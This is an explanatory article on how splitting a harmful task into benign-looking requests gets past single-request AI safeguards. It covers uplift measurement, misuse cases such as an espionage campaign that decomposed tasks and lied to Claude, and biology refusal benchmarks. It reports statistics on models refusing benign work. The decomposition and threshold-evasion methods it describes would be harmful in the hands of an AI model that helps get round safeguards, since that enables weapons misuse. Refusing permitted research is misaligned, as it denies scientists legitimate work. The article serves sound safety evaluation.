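# Step-by-step questioning and the measurement of dangerous uplift from AI models

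## How separate answers can add up to a dangerous capability

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer questions on most technical subjects, including some that bear on biological, chemical and other weapons. Their developers train them to refuse requests for help with serious harm, and many also add filters that block such requests. A person who already knows part of a dangerous task may never need to make such a request, because they can ask ordinary questions about the parts they lack, over days or weeks, and combine the answers. Since about 2023, researchers have tried to measure how much this helps, and developers use the results to decide, before releasing a model, how strongly to protect it.

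### Judging one request at a time

A single-request safeguard is a refusal rule or filter that decides from the current request alone. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes such filters for a hypothetical developer. A classifier (a program trained to sort text into categories) reads every request and rejects harmful ones at once. A second classifier reads the request together with the model's answer and can block the answer. The design also suspends accounts that repeatedly make suspicious requests, but it relies on the classifiers to identify those requests, so an account is not suspended if none of its requests looks suspicious on its own. A stateful monitor, by contrast, considers the earlier requests themselves, from one conversation, one account or many accounts.

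Many requests near a dangerous subject are dual-use, meaning they serve both legitimate and harmful purposes. A locksmith's apprentice and a burglar can ask how a lock works in exactly the same words, so the request alone doesn't show which of them is asking. A safeguard that refuses the apprentice makes a false block, and one that answers the burglar helps him a little.

Decomposition means splitting a task into separate requests whose answers someone later combines. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, formalize this with two AI models. An attacker breaks a harmful task into smaller tasks that look benign, gives these to a capable model with safeguards, and then has a weaker model, which refuses nothing, combine the answers. A person working without the weaker model combines the answers themselves. People with harmless aims follow the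 same pattern when they learn almost anything. Someone who has never baked bread, for example, might ask about yeast on Monday and oven temperatures on Thursday.

The pattern is harder to notice when the person asking already knows part of the task. A beginner has to ask what the steps are, and that question tends to reveal the purpose. Someone who can already do eight of the ten steps asks only about the remaining two, and a reader who sees only those questions may be unable to tell what the other eight steps are.

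### What two averages disclose

A simple example is a payroll system that withholds individual salaries but gives averages for groups. It reports that the ten people in an office earn 50,000 on average, and that the nine of them without Ana earn 49,000 on average. Both answers follow the system's rule, but together they reveal Ana's salary. The ten people earn 500,000 in total and the nine earn 441,000, so Ana earns the difference, 59,000.

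The averages over ten people and over nine are each harmless on their own, and a minimum group size of five would allow both. The second request need not name Ana, because the average for everyone who joined the office before this year gives the same figure if she is the only one who joined this year. Refusing either request would protect her, but a system has no basis for refusing the second unless it keeps a record of the first.

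Even a complete record fails against someone who brings part of the answer along. Suppose a published budget gives the office's total wage bill as 500,000. One average, for the nine, is then enough, and the payroll system's records contain a single harmless request. (Formal measures exist for how much a set of permitted answers reveals, and they too depend on what the person knew beforehand.)

People who handle government secrets faced this problem long before chatbots. US intelligence workers call it the mosaic effect, in which fragments that reveal nothing sensitive separately can reveal a great deal together. *Executive Order 13526* (2009), the Obama administration's rules for classifying national security information, lets officials classify a compilation of unclassified items if the compilation reveals an additional association or relationship that itself meets the standards for classification,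 and if the individual items do not already reveal it. Ana's salary would meet the second condition, since neither average discloses it. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) quoted the same wording from an earlier order, number 13292, and reported that the US Navy had told its classifiers to consider classification by compilation because of the volume of data the Navy sends and stores.

Classifying the government's compilation doesn't stop an adversary from making the same one out of freely available items. The consistent remedy would be to classify some of the items, but that would take useful and mostly harmless information away from everyone else. An AI developer faces a similar choice between refusing to provide the parts and letting users assemble the whole. The developer has no compiled document to classify, because the user does the compiling. But it can see the requests, at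 least those from one account, whereas a government usually can't see who is collecting its published reports.

The mosaic argument also has no built-in limit. Agencies have used it to withhold records under freedom-of-information law, but it could justify withholding nearly anything, since nearly any fragment could belong to some sensitive picture. The same is true of questions about chemistry. An answer's potential to contribute to a dangerous task is a weak reason to withhold it until someone has estimated how much it contributes.

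### Decomposition and jailbreaks

A jailbreak is an input designed to make a model produce a forbidden answer. Clymer and colleagues define the most powerful kind, a universal jailbreak, as a function that turns any question into a new input that the model answers as it would without restrictions. On the payroll system, a jailbreak would make the software print Ana's salary, whereas decomposition yields two averages that the system's owner was willing to give out.

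The two differ in whether a forbidden answer ever appears. The number of messages doesn't distinguish them, since one of the jailbreaks that Brown and colleagues tested takes several turns. A person may also use both in the same attempt.

The distinction between jailbreaks and decomposition matters most when a developer tries to fix the problem. After a jailbreak, the developer can find the response that broke the policy and train the model and the filters on it. After a successful decomposition, there may be no such response. The developer can then change the policy to refuse more of the parts, which also blocks more legitimate requests, or start to examine requests together. Testing for jailbreaks is also limited. If a team tries hard to extract forbidden answers and fails, it has good evidence that the model resists jailbreaks, but it has learned rather little about what a patient person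 could assemble from permitted answers.

### Uplift and its baseline

Uplift is how much a model improves a person's performance on a task, compared with the same person using a stated baseline such as the internet. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which reports interviews with 16 specialists experienced in such measurements, describes human uplift studies as measuring how far access to a model shifts performance relative to what would have happened without it. The same person can't do a task for the first time both with and without a model, so researchers usually assign people at random to a group with the model or a control group without it, and compare the results.

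Researchers dispute the word "uplift" because it presumes an improvement, when a model may also leave performance unchanged or make it worse. For this reason, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids it as a main label, and Paskov and colleagues call the term "human uplift study" a misnomer. The word is still in use, so it is safest to read uplift as a quantity that can be zero or negative.

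An uplift figure is hard to interpret without its baseline, which in safety studies is usually a control group with basic internet access. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for evaluations of chemical and biological risk, explains that it is becoming harder to keep AI help out of the control group, because search engines now include AI-generated material and participants can open a commercial chatbot at home after the session. If those tools help with the task, the control group does better and the measured uplift shrinks, even though the tested model is no less capable.

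Other baselines measure different things. Brown and colleagues subtract the success rate of a weak model without safeguards, because an attacker could have used that model anyway. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) considers comparing a new release with other available models to find its marginal risk. It warns against relying on this as a policy, particularly for open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, and calls the practice a slippery slope. For example, suppose each new model raises a person's chance of success by 5 percentage points over the previous model, and developers act only on a rise of at least 10 points. After six releases, the chance of success has risen by 30 points and no developer has acted.

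Measured uplift also depends on which version of the model is tested. A safeguarded model is the model as deployed, with refusal training and filters. A helpful-only model lacks refusal training, and researchers use it to measure what the model could contribute. The two may differ enormously in how much they help someone who asks directly for a forbidden answer, but the gap could be much smaller for someone who asks about the parts, because the safeguarded model may answer most of the same questions.

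The person's starting point needs the same care. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of uplift in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risk. Generative uplift is the gain when a model helps to create a plan from scratch, and revisionist uplift is the gain when it helps to improve an existing plan. The person with partial knowledge is closer to the revisionist case. The study deliberately used participants with some knowledge. In three of the four fields, they had to have completed at least one college-level course in the subject but not a degree in it. Participants without professional training in the tested field are usually called novices, and other studies set different criteria for them.

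To measure revisionist uplift, Gupta and colleagues had one group plan with the internet on the first day and revise with the model on the second. No group spent a second day revising without the model, so part of any improvement might come from the extra day. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* says more generally that an earlier measurement of the same people does not replace a randomised control group, although researchers call both a "baseline".

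### Filling two gaps

In the payroll example, two averages are enough to calculate Ana's salary exactly. In any practical task, a person with correct technical answers still has to carry out the work and may fail. A simple mathematical model with invented numbers illustrates this.

Suppose a person can do every step of a task except two. They have a 0.2 chance of completing each of those steps without help and a 0.8 chance with a model's answers, which can be wrong or misread. If success at one step does not change the chance of success at the other, the chance of completing both is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 without help and 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 with it.

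The two answers are equally good, but the second adds more. The first raises the chance from 0.04 to 0.16, a gain of 12 percentage points, and the second raises it from 0.16 to 0.64, a gain of 48. These figures are the same whichever step the person gets help with first, so the larger gain comes from filling the last gap. This is a problem for safeguards that assess each request separately, because the harm an answer can do depends on how many gaps remain, which may not be evident from the request.

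If the task also includes a hands-on step with a 0.1 chance of success, and answers do not improve that chance, the chance of completing the whole task becomes 0.1 × 0.04 = 0.004 without help and 0.1 × 0.64 = 0.064 with it.

| Task | Without help | With help | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two unfamiliar steps | 0.04 | 0.64 | 16 | 0.60 |
| Two unfamiliar steps and a hands-on step | 0.004 | 0.064 | 16 | 0.06 |
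| Two unfamiliar steps that succeed or fail together | 0.2 | 0.8 | 4 | 0.60 |

The last row drops the independence assumption. Skill probably carries over between steps, so a person who manages the first unfamiliar step is more likely to manage the second. In the extreme case, the same people succeed at both, and the chances of completing both steps are 0.2 and 0.8. The difference is still 0.60, but the ratio falls from 16 to 4. Multiplying chances across many steps can therefore give very large ratios that depend heavily on the independence assumption.

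The ratio is the relative uplift and the difference is the absolute uplift. If the answers do not improve a step, that step multiplies both chances by the same number, so it cancels out of the ratio but shrinks the difference. In this model, a study that tested only the two unfamiliar steps would find the right relative uplift for the whole task but overstate the absolute uplift tenfold.

Either figure is misleading on its own. A model that makes success sixteen times as likely could raise the number of successes from 4 to 64 in 100 attempts, or from 4 to 64 in 1,000. In the second case the increase is only about six percentage points, yet 60 of the 64 successes would not have happened without the model.

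Published work measures uplift both as a ratio and as a difference. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) divides the average risk with AI by the average baseline risk. Clymer and colleagues subtract the risk that would exist without the assistant from the risk with the safeguarded assistant in use. The choice of measure can determine whether uplift counts as material. Gupta and colleagues count it as material only if it passes statistical tests and the increase is at least a tenth of the measure's range. On a scale from 0 to 100%, a rise from 4% to 64% meets the range requirement and a rise from 0.4% to 6.4% does not, although both are sixteenfold.

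There is a decent case for using ratios when the outcome is rare and terrible. *A Pragmatic Framework for Bayesian Utility Magnitude-Based Decisions* (2025), a work on general statistics, gives the example of a health campaign that halves sudden infant deaths from 0.04% to 0.02%. The absolute change looks trivial, but the halving is plainly what matters. Ratios are fragile in small studies, however. If nobody in the control group succeeds, the ratio has no finite value, and if one person succeeds, a second success would halve the ratio. The *Principles and Guidelines* recommend reporting effects in their original units, with a standardised measure and confidence intervals. If a report also gives each group's success rate, readers can calculate both the ratio and the difference.

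For biology, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) describes a pattern much like the table's second row, with large uplift in information and low, uncertain uplift across the full chain of steps. Hands-on skill is a barrier, but only laboratory trials can establish how large it is, and a figure such as 0.1 for a single try may overstate it. If the person can make ten independent tries at the hands-on step, and no failure ends the attempt, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.65. The chance of completing the whole task is then about 0.03 without the model and about 0.42 with it. The answers and the ratio of 16 are unchanged, but the absolute uplift has gone from 6 percentage points to 39.

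## What documented cases of misuse show

Police and AI developers have published a small number of cases in which people used chatbots while preparing attacks, frauds or weapons. Brown and colleagues, whose benchmark tests defences against decomposition, cite two of these cases and call decomposition attacks "common in practice". A case supports that claim only if each request was acceptable on its own. To judge uplift, we also need to know whether the person could easily have found the information elsewhere and whether the model changed what happened. Details of who noticed the misuse, and when, help to establish whether a safeguard could have stopped it.

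### The Las Vegas explosion

On January 1, 2025, Matthew Livelsberger, a US Army Special Forces soldier, shot himself in a Tesla Cybertruck just before it exploded outside the Trump International Hotel in Las Vegas. The explosion caused minor injuries to seven people and almost no damage to the hotel, according to an Associated Press report published by Fortune, *Man who exploded Tesla Cybertruck outside Trump hotel used ChatGPT* (2025). Police said his ChatGPT searches included questions about explosive targets, ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona.

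Brown and colleagues quote this short list, and every question on it looks fairly ordinary. The police list was longer, with 22 questions. A reporter put them all to ChatGPT for the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Was AI a catalyst in the Cybertruck explosion?* (2025) and got detailed answers to 21. ChatGPT refused only the question about setting off the explosive material. Livelsberger may have received different answers, since a chatbot can respond differently to the same question on another day.

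The Las Vegas case is a rather weak example of decomposition, because Livelsberger doesn't seem to have disguised anything. Tom's Hardware reported that he sent at least 17 prompts within an hour, in simple English and without the usual jailbreak wording. Some of his questions were harmless on their own, but others were openly about explosives. Emma Pierson, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told the newspaper that some of the content was plainly the kind a model should refuse. A stricter safeguard that checks each request separately might therefore have stopped part of the exchange.

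OpenAI told CBS News, in *Tesla Cybertruck bomber used ChatGPT to plan Las Vegas attack, police say*, that ChatGPT had given information already public on the internet, along with warnings against illegal activity. Andrew Maynard, a professor at Arizona State University, agreed that Livelsberger could have found it elsewhere. David Gunkel, a philosopher of technology, emphasized ChatGPT's speed, because someone using a search engine has to read through the results. The reporter needed less than eight minutes for all 22 questions. A model that saves time provides some uplift even when the information is public, though saving a few hours may not have mattered to a determined, trained soldier.

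The Las Vegas sheriff, Kevin McMahill, called the use of AI a "game changer" and said ChatGPT had helped Livelsberger build the device. Investigators had not yet established what set off the explosion when McMahill said this. His claim was about what Livelsberger used, and nobody has published evidence of what Livelsberger would have done without a chatbot.

### Palm Springs and Montreal

On May 17, 2025, Guy Edward Bartkus drove a car bomb to a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. The explosion killed him, injured others and destroyed the building. The official account of his AI use is a single sentence in the Justice Department's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support*, a press release about another man, Daniel Park. According to records from an AI chat application, in January, almost four months before the attack, Bartkus researched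 how to make powerful explosions. The department did not name the application or describe its answers.

A question about making powerful explosions does not look ordinary, and safeguards are designed to refuse it. The case is evidence that a bomber consulted a chatbot, but there is no sign that he hid his purpose by splitting his question into innocuous requests. The department did not address whether he could have found the same information elsewhere.

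It is also unclear whether the chatbot contributed to the result. Prosecutors alleged that Park shipped Bartkus large amounts of explosive ingredients, stayed at his home for two weeks and ran "experiments" with him in a garage. KIRO 7 reported that Park died in federal custody in June 2025, so the allegations apparently never went to trial.

In a more recent case, police in Montreal arrested a teenager in late August 2026 on suspicion of planning a school attack, and allege that the teenager used AI in the potential planning, according to the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism's (ICCT) *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI*. The details remain confidential, so all four questions are still open.

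### Weapons work in a developer's records

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) provides much better evidence of deliberate splitting. It covers misuse that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one case, a group in northern Yemen used Claude to write software for guided weapons and divided the work among many sessions so that no single session revealed their full intent. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests, but not all.

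This group resembles the person with partial knowledge more closely than either bomber does. It already had hardware and relevant expertise, and used Claude in place of human software engineers. Some of the software it built on was open source, so Claude probably helped by doing engineering work rather than by providing access to secrets. The group test-fired a guided rocket, but the test apparently failed, and within hours members were asking Claude why. Anthropic has no evidence that the group ever fielded a working weapon.

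In another case, a Russia-based buyer used Claude to find suppliers and draft purchasing documents, probably for government and defence customers. Anthropic describes the requests as seeming "individually mundane", and much of the information came from commercial marketplaces. But the buyer also had Claude help write briefings that openly described the purchases as a way around European trade controls. A person who hands most of a project to a chatbot may find it hard to keep every request harmless-looking. Claude saved labour by automating work that a purchasing clerk would otherwise have done by hand, but Anthropic does not show that the purchases would have failed without it.

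The report's biology cases are harder to classify as misuse. Anthropic says the people involved are working scientists and does not claim that they intended harm. One researcher, in a region where Anthropic doesn't offer its service, exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning bird flu research. Anthropic's classifiers blocked this subject on its stronger models, so all the exchanges used its weakest ones. Anthropic estimates that the uplift was limited, mainly clerical help with data analysis and study design. In two other cases, researchers worked on toxins largely without interruption. The classifier was built to keep novices away from known weapons, and this research could equally have led to medicines.

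### Fraudulent job applications and espionage

Two cases that don't involve weapons show more clearly how people divide work. OpenAI's *Deceptive Employment Scheme* (2025) describes how the company banned accounts that appeared to be preparing fraudulent applications for remote jobs. The behaviour matched schemes that others have linked to North Korea, although OpenAI could not determine where the users were. They used ChatGPT at each stage of the employment process, from writing résumés to answering interview questions.

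Asking for help with a résumé is acceptable, and such help is easy to find elsewhere. Some other requests were more suspicious, such as how to make a company laptop appear to be in another country. The model could increase the number of job applications, since the users tried to automate them. Brown and colleagues write that the attackers achieved uplift by combining the answers. OpenAI makes a weaker claim, saying that it cannot independently assess whether the operations succeeded.

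The espionage case is the strongest evidence that a model changed what attackers could do. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers broke the work into small tasks that seemed innocent, withheld the full context from Claude, and lied about who they were. Anthropic calls the whole approach a jailbreak, so the case combines splitting up tasks with jailbreaking.

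Claude was carrying out the work itself, so it hardly matters here whether the information was available elsewhere. Anthropic estimates that AI performed 80 to 90% of the campaign, with a person making perhaps four to six critical decisions in each hacking operation. The group tried to break into roughly thirty targets and succeeded in a small number of cases. Claude sometimes invented login details or presented public information as secret. A human team would have needed far more time to do the same amount of work, but a state-sponsored group might have been able to break into those few targets without Claude.

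### Who noticed, and when

| Case | Who found the AI use | When |
|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas explosion | Police | Within a week after the attack |
| Palm Springs bombing | Federal investigators | Made public about two and a half weeks after the attack |
| Guided weapons in Yemen | Anthropic | Accounts still active after the failed rocket test |
| Bird flu research | Anthropic | May 2026, in an exchange lasting several weeks |
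| Fraudulent job applications | OpenAI | Reported in February and June 2025 |
| Espionage campaign | Anthropic | Mid-September 2025, after which it banned accounts over ten days |

In both bombings, investigators learned of the chatbot only after the explosion. McMahill said he didn't think Livelsberger's searches could have raised any flags beforehand, and Tom's Hardware reported that he knew of no government tracking that would have caught them. But unlike the police, OpenAI had the questions passing through its own system. Many questions on one subject within an hour should be among the easiest patterns for a stateful monitor to detect. At the time, it was unclear whether any of OpenAI's safeguards had triggered.

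OpenAI says that using ChatGPT at every step probably made the job applicants more efficient but also made them easier to find, because the company could see the whole workflow. In the October 2025 edition of *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, OpenAI describes looking at patterns of behaviour rather than isolated interactions, as a stateful monitor does.

A filter that checks a single request can still prompt a wider investigation. In May 2026, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a grant application for research on making a virus more transmissible. Investigators traced the application to a platform serving dozens of researchers, whose developer had arranged for a competitor's model to handle requests that Claude would refuse. Most of the activity lay outside the blocked request.

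### Why cases do not give a rate

The public can read about a case of misuse only if somebody discovers it and somebody decides to publish it. People who caused an explosion or sent a request that looked suspicious are more likely to be discovered. A person who asked only ordinary questions, and then gave up or failed quietly, would probably appear in no report. Striking cases are also more likely to be published, and Anthropic says that the ones in its 2026 report "aren't typical misuse".

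Even a large count of detected cases doesn't show how many went undetected. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. If those were half of all such accounts, the total was 1,664, and if they were one in a hundred, it was 83,200. The count also doesn't show how many of the users split their work to hide its purpose. Brown and colleagues may be right that decomposition is common, but the two incidents they describe show only that something like it happens.

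Each developer also sees only part of what a person does. OpenAI acknowledged in the June 2025 edition of its threat report that it is "only one part of the world of AI", and Anthropic can see only the use of Claude. If someone splits their questions between the two companies, neither sees them all. Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, expects developers to see even less in future. His *Report on the Malicious Uses of AI* (2025) called such reports a "brief window" and predicted that within a year malicious users would run models on their own machines. By September 2026 this had partly come true. Anthropic was still finding weapons developers on Claude, but one China-based user ran a private model alongside it, and the group in Yemen had built an offline simulation toolkit that didn't need Claude.

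Incident reports are weaker still as evidence of uplift, because they have no control group. Suppose that 100 people plan attacks, 40 of them consult a chatbot, and each person has a one in ten chance of carrying out the attack whether or not they consult it. On average, there will be ten attacks, and police will find chatbot records in four of them, even though the chatbot made no attack more likely.

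Now suppose the chatbot doubles its users' chances to two in ten. Users would then carry out eight attacks and non-users six, so the share with chatbot records would rise to 57%. But the share would also be 57% if the chatbot had no effect and 57 of the 100 planners had used it. To tell these cases apart, an investigator would need to know how many people planned attacks with and without chatbots, including everyone who gave up. Even then, people who use chatbots may differ from the others in skill or determination.

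Anthropic tries to judge uplift in its cyber cases by considering how AI affected an actor's speed, scale and depth. These judgments come from people who know the records well, and they may be the best available for a single case. But they also require an estimate of what the same actor would have done without Claude, which cannot be determined from the records.

A search over a fixed period comes closer to measuring the rate of misuse than a collection of notable incidents does. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 distinct research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science. Some had notable dual-use potential, but Anthropic did not say how many. The search could cover only activity that Anthropic had linked to those institutions.

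## Biology refusal benchmarks that score one question at a time

Incident reports cover only misuse that somebody noticed. A refusal benchmark avoids this problem by giving every model the same set of prompts. Experts decide beforehand which prompts a model should decline, and the refusal rate is the share of those it declines. Recent benchmarks also include prompts that a model should answer, because otherwise a model that declined everything would get a perfect score.

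### Asking about dangerous topics directly

*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) measured whether models decline dangerous biological topics when asked about them outright. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote 542 prompts, each of which passed three rounds of review. A model should decline 398 of them if it doesn't know who is asking. Of these, 249 concern a narrow set of topics that could contribute to a catastrophe, and 149 concern dual-use research that the team would let verified scientists ask about. A model should always answer the other 144, many of which are deliberately close to the boundary, such as questions about widely known facts on a risky subject.

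The team tested 52 models from ten developers. Each model received each prompt ten times, as a single message and without tools. A block by the developer's filter counted as a refusal. Otherwise, three smaller models voted on whether the response contained the specific content that the user had requested. A response that included this content with a warning counted as an answer, while a vague response that left it out counted as a refusal.

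Refusal rates on the 398 prompts ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Most models answered more than 98% of the harmless prompts, but Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3%, the lowest share of any model. The harmless prompts it refused were mostly close to the boundary with harmful ones, rather than ordinary biology questions.

The averages don't show a large gap in one theme, which the team does not name. That theme accounted for 42 to 45% of the dangerous prompts that the four strictest models answered, and most of the 52 models answered every prompt in it.

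The scores also went out of date quickly. When Marshall and colleagues retested four models on July 2, 2026, only weeks after the first run, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score had risen from 45.5% to 73.5%. GPT-5.5 had fallen from 67.2% to 52.3%, and Grok 4.20 from 80.2% to 68.0%. Claude Opus 4.8 held steady at about 95%. Nearly all of Gemini's refusals in the second run came from a filter around the model, whereas none had in the first.

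### Refusing the right requests

In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) argue that the refusal rate ranks models wrongly. They focus mainly on researchers who use a model to run a chain of protein-design steps, where one refusal stops the whole chain. Their benchmark has 47 sets of three prompts. The prompts in a set share the same task and differ only in the target protein, which may be an ordinary human protein (benign), a protein from a serious pathogen (borderline), or a toxin or a protein from a tightly regulated pathogen (dual-use).

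A model that responds to risk should refuse more often as the target becomes more dangerous. The team measures this with Youden's J, a statistic from medical testing. Here, J is the refusal rate on dual-use prompts minus the rate on benign ones. A J of 1 means the model refuses every dual-use prompt and no benign one, and a J of 0 means it refuses both equally often. The team also wrote 15 prompts with an openly harmful aim, which any well-designed model should refuse. Five of the 19 models illustrate the range of results.

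| Model | All 141 prompts | Benign | Dual-use | Openly harmful | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 94.6% | 91.5% | 95.3% | 100% | 0.04 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.9% | 76.6% | 100% | 100% | 0.23 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.0% | 33.3% | 100% | 100% | 0.67 |
| Grok 4.20 | 46.3% | 3.0% | 81.7% | 100% | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.8% | 3.8% | 17.0% | 96.0% | 0.13 |

Kimi K2.6 has the highest refusal rate of the 19 models, but it refuses work on human proteins almost as often as work on toxins. Grok 4.20 ranks seventh by refusal rate but has the best J. Claude Opus 4.7 refuses benign prompts more than twice as often as Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 already refused every dual-use prompt, so Opus 4.7 could not refuse more of them.

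J also has a weakness, because it treats every refusal of a dual-use prompt as correct. These prompts have a legitimate research purpose, and some ask for a molecule that binds to a dangerous protein, as a treatment might. If the openly harmful prompts replace the dual-use ones in the formula, Gemini 3.1 Pro's J rises from 0.13 to 0.92. Weidener and colleagues report both versions and prefer the dual-use version, because telling similar requests apart is harder. But whether Gemini's low refusal rate on dual-use research is a fault depends on a judgment about who should have access to that research.

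Counting refusals also misses much of what models do. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a partial answer with caveats to 64.3% of the dual-use prompts. Weidener and colleagues say such answers could be anything from a full procedure with a disclaimer to a harmless change of subject. They haven't yet assessed the content, so nobody knows how much these answers help.

The choice of prompts matters at least as much as the formula. Claude Opus 4.7 refused about 21% of the harmless prompts in BioTIER and 77% of those in RefusalBench. BioTIER's harmless prompts tend to be short and conceptual, while RefusalBench's are requests for design work. Even within RefusalBench, Anthropic's four models together refused 10.1% of harmless prompts about predicting a protein's structure and 83.6% of those about designing enzymes. A model's false refusal rate therefore means little without a description of the tasks it was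 given.

### Hazards outside the wording of the request

In both benchmarks, the wording of the prompt reveals the dangerous topic. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can find a hazard that the wording doesn't mention. It gives AI agents, models that can open files and use software tools, 61 routine tasks adapted from published research and 46 fictional tasks that conceal a hazard. In a concealed-hazard task, the agent might be asked to help produce a protein without being told that the sequence in the attached file is a toxin. To refuse for the right reason, the agent has to analyse the file competently, so these tasks test biological skill as well as caution.

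Across 16 combinations of model and agent software, refusal rates ranged from 7 to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1 to 62% on the hazardous ones. Nearly every combination refused the routine tasks more often than the hazardous ones. The design partly explains this, because the routine tasks are full of words such as "pathogen" and the team wrote the hazardous ones to avoid them. The result is good evidence that safeguards react to vocabulary, but it doesn't mean they block more honest work than dangerous work in everyday use.

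Most refusals came from the developers' filters, before the agent looked at anything. GPT-5.5's filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks, and the model itself declined another 4%. Wintermute and colleagues also asked agents to judge whether a task was safe instead of doing it. This raised the share of hazardous tasks that GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly refused from 13% to between 14.5 and 19.6%. The improvement is small, and the team calls it preliminary because the filters blocked so many runs.

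Concealed hazards and decomposed tasks both involve requests that look harmless. With a concealed hazard, the attached file contains everything needed to recognise the toxin, so a more capable agent could find it. But when someone splits a task across several requests, an agent can't find the missing context in the current one, however closely it looks.

*Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (Mahato, 2026) describes another problem with refusal rates. (The "uplift" in the title is a change in benchmark scores, not in what people can do.) An organisation may put its own safeguard between a developer's model and its users, and a refusal rate for the whole system doesn't separate the safeguard's effect from that of the developer's blocks. In tests of added safeguards on Claude Opus, Anthropic's own blocks already produced a gap of 55.3 percentage points between dual-use and benign requests. Two added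 safeguards changed this gap by −4.3 and 0.0 points, although the overall score would have made both look effective. An added safeguard also can't restore answers that the developer has blocked, so the developer's false blocks set a minimum for the whole system. Anthropic refused 33.1% of legitimate biology questions put to Claude Opus 4.8.

### From a refusal rate to protection

A developer whose model has a high refusal rate would like to conclude that the model gives little help to people with harmful aims. The argument would be roughly that the benchmark's prompts resemble what such people would ask, the model refuses nearly all of them, and anyone it refuses has to go without the information.

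The premise that the person has to go without the information is false. To test the payroll system from the first section, a benchmark designer would ask for Ana's salary in many ways, and the system would refuse every time. The designer would include the two group averages among the questions the system should answer, since each is legitimate, and the system would answer both. It would score a perfect J of 1 but still disclose her salary through the two averages.

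Nobody has shown that the harmless answers in BioTIER are dangerous in combination, and many are textbook material. But if some set of permitted answers were, the benchmark would still score each one as a success. Detecting the danger would require scoring what the answers reveal together.

Wintermute and colleagues write that harm is unlikely to come from a single prompt and would take many exchanges, alternating with laboratory results. Marshall and colleagues did not test multi-turn conversations, and they describe their score as an upper bound on access to information, not as a measure of uplift. That bound is reasonable for the questions on their list, since an answer might be wrong or useless, but it does not limit what someone could learn from other questions.

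A person refused by one model can also ask another. DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 379 of BioTIER's 398 dangerous prompts, so one developer's high refusal rate protects the public only to the extent that its model is more capable than those that answer.

A low refusal rate doesn't reliably indicate a dangerous model either. Quan, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, gave 32 models 631 requests to design toxin proteins. They then used prediction software to check whether each resulting sequence resembled a real protein and was likely to be toxic. Across the models, the refusal rate had almost no correlation (−0.05) with the share of requests that produced such a sequence. GPT-5.2 refused 42.3% of the requests and DeepSeek-V3 refused none, yet their shares were 24.1% and 24.4%. Some models refused nothing but produced almost no plausible toxins because they were bad at biology.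 If such a model got better at biology, it could become more dangerous with no change in its refusal rate.

The five models that refused more than 90% of the requests produced a flagged sequence at most 1.1% of the time. But GPT-5, one of those five, produced flagged sequences 52% of the time on a set of 50 reworded requests. The flags are based on software predictions, and nobody made the proteins to see whether they worked.

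### A filter tested over four turns

Quan and colleagues then built a filter, BioSafe-Guard, which estimates the risk of each request from 0 to 1 and blocks anything above 0.5. It blocked 98.9% of the prompts in their benchmark, SPIKE-Bench. They also tested it on 90 four-turn conversations that spread a harmful request over the turns, with the filter judging each turn separately. It caught 51.1% of the conversations at the first turn and 97.8% by the third.

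The filter had missed 44 conversations after the first turn but only two after the third. Part of the improvement comes from having several chances. If the filter had an independent 51.1% chance of catching the conversation at each turn, it would catch 1 − 0.489³, or about 88%, within three turns. The actual figure is higher, so the later turns probably revealed more than the first.

This is evidence for single-request safeguards, since a person who splits up a task may still have to ask at least one revealing question. But Quan and colleagues acknowledge that harm spread thinly enough could stay below the threshold at every turn. If the filter gives each of four requests a risk of 0.3, it blocks none of them, and since it keeps no record, it would treat a fortieth the same way. Extra turns help the filter catch someone only if each one has some chance of crossing the threshold, and a person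 with partial knowledge may be able to leave out the revealing questions.

Repeated checks also make false blocks more likely for honest users. BioSafe-Guard blocked 1.0% of benign protein-design prompts. If blocks are independent, a researcher who sends 20 such prompts has about an 18% chance (1 − 0.99²⁰) of at least one false block. Lowering the threshold to catch harm spread thinly across many prompts would tend to raise that figure.

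### What single questions measure well

Refusal benchmarks are cheap to repeat. A full run of BioTIER takes 5,420 responses per model and no human participants, so the team could spot large changes in three models within weeks. Studies with people are too slow and expensive to repeat every time a developer adjusts a filter.

These benchmarks also measure whether a model answers dangerous questions asked directly, which matters because some people, apparently including the Las Vegas bomber, don't disguise what they are asking for. If a model answers direct questions about catastrophic topics, nobody needs to split them into smaller ones. A low refusal rate is therefore a clear warning about any model that knows the subject well, though a high rate is weak evidence of protection.

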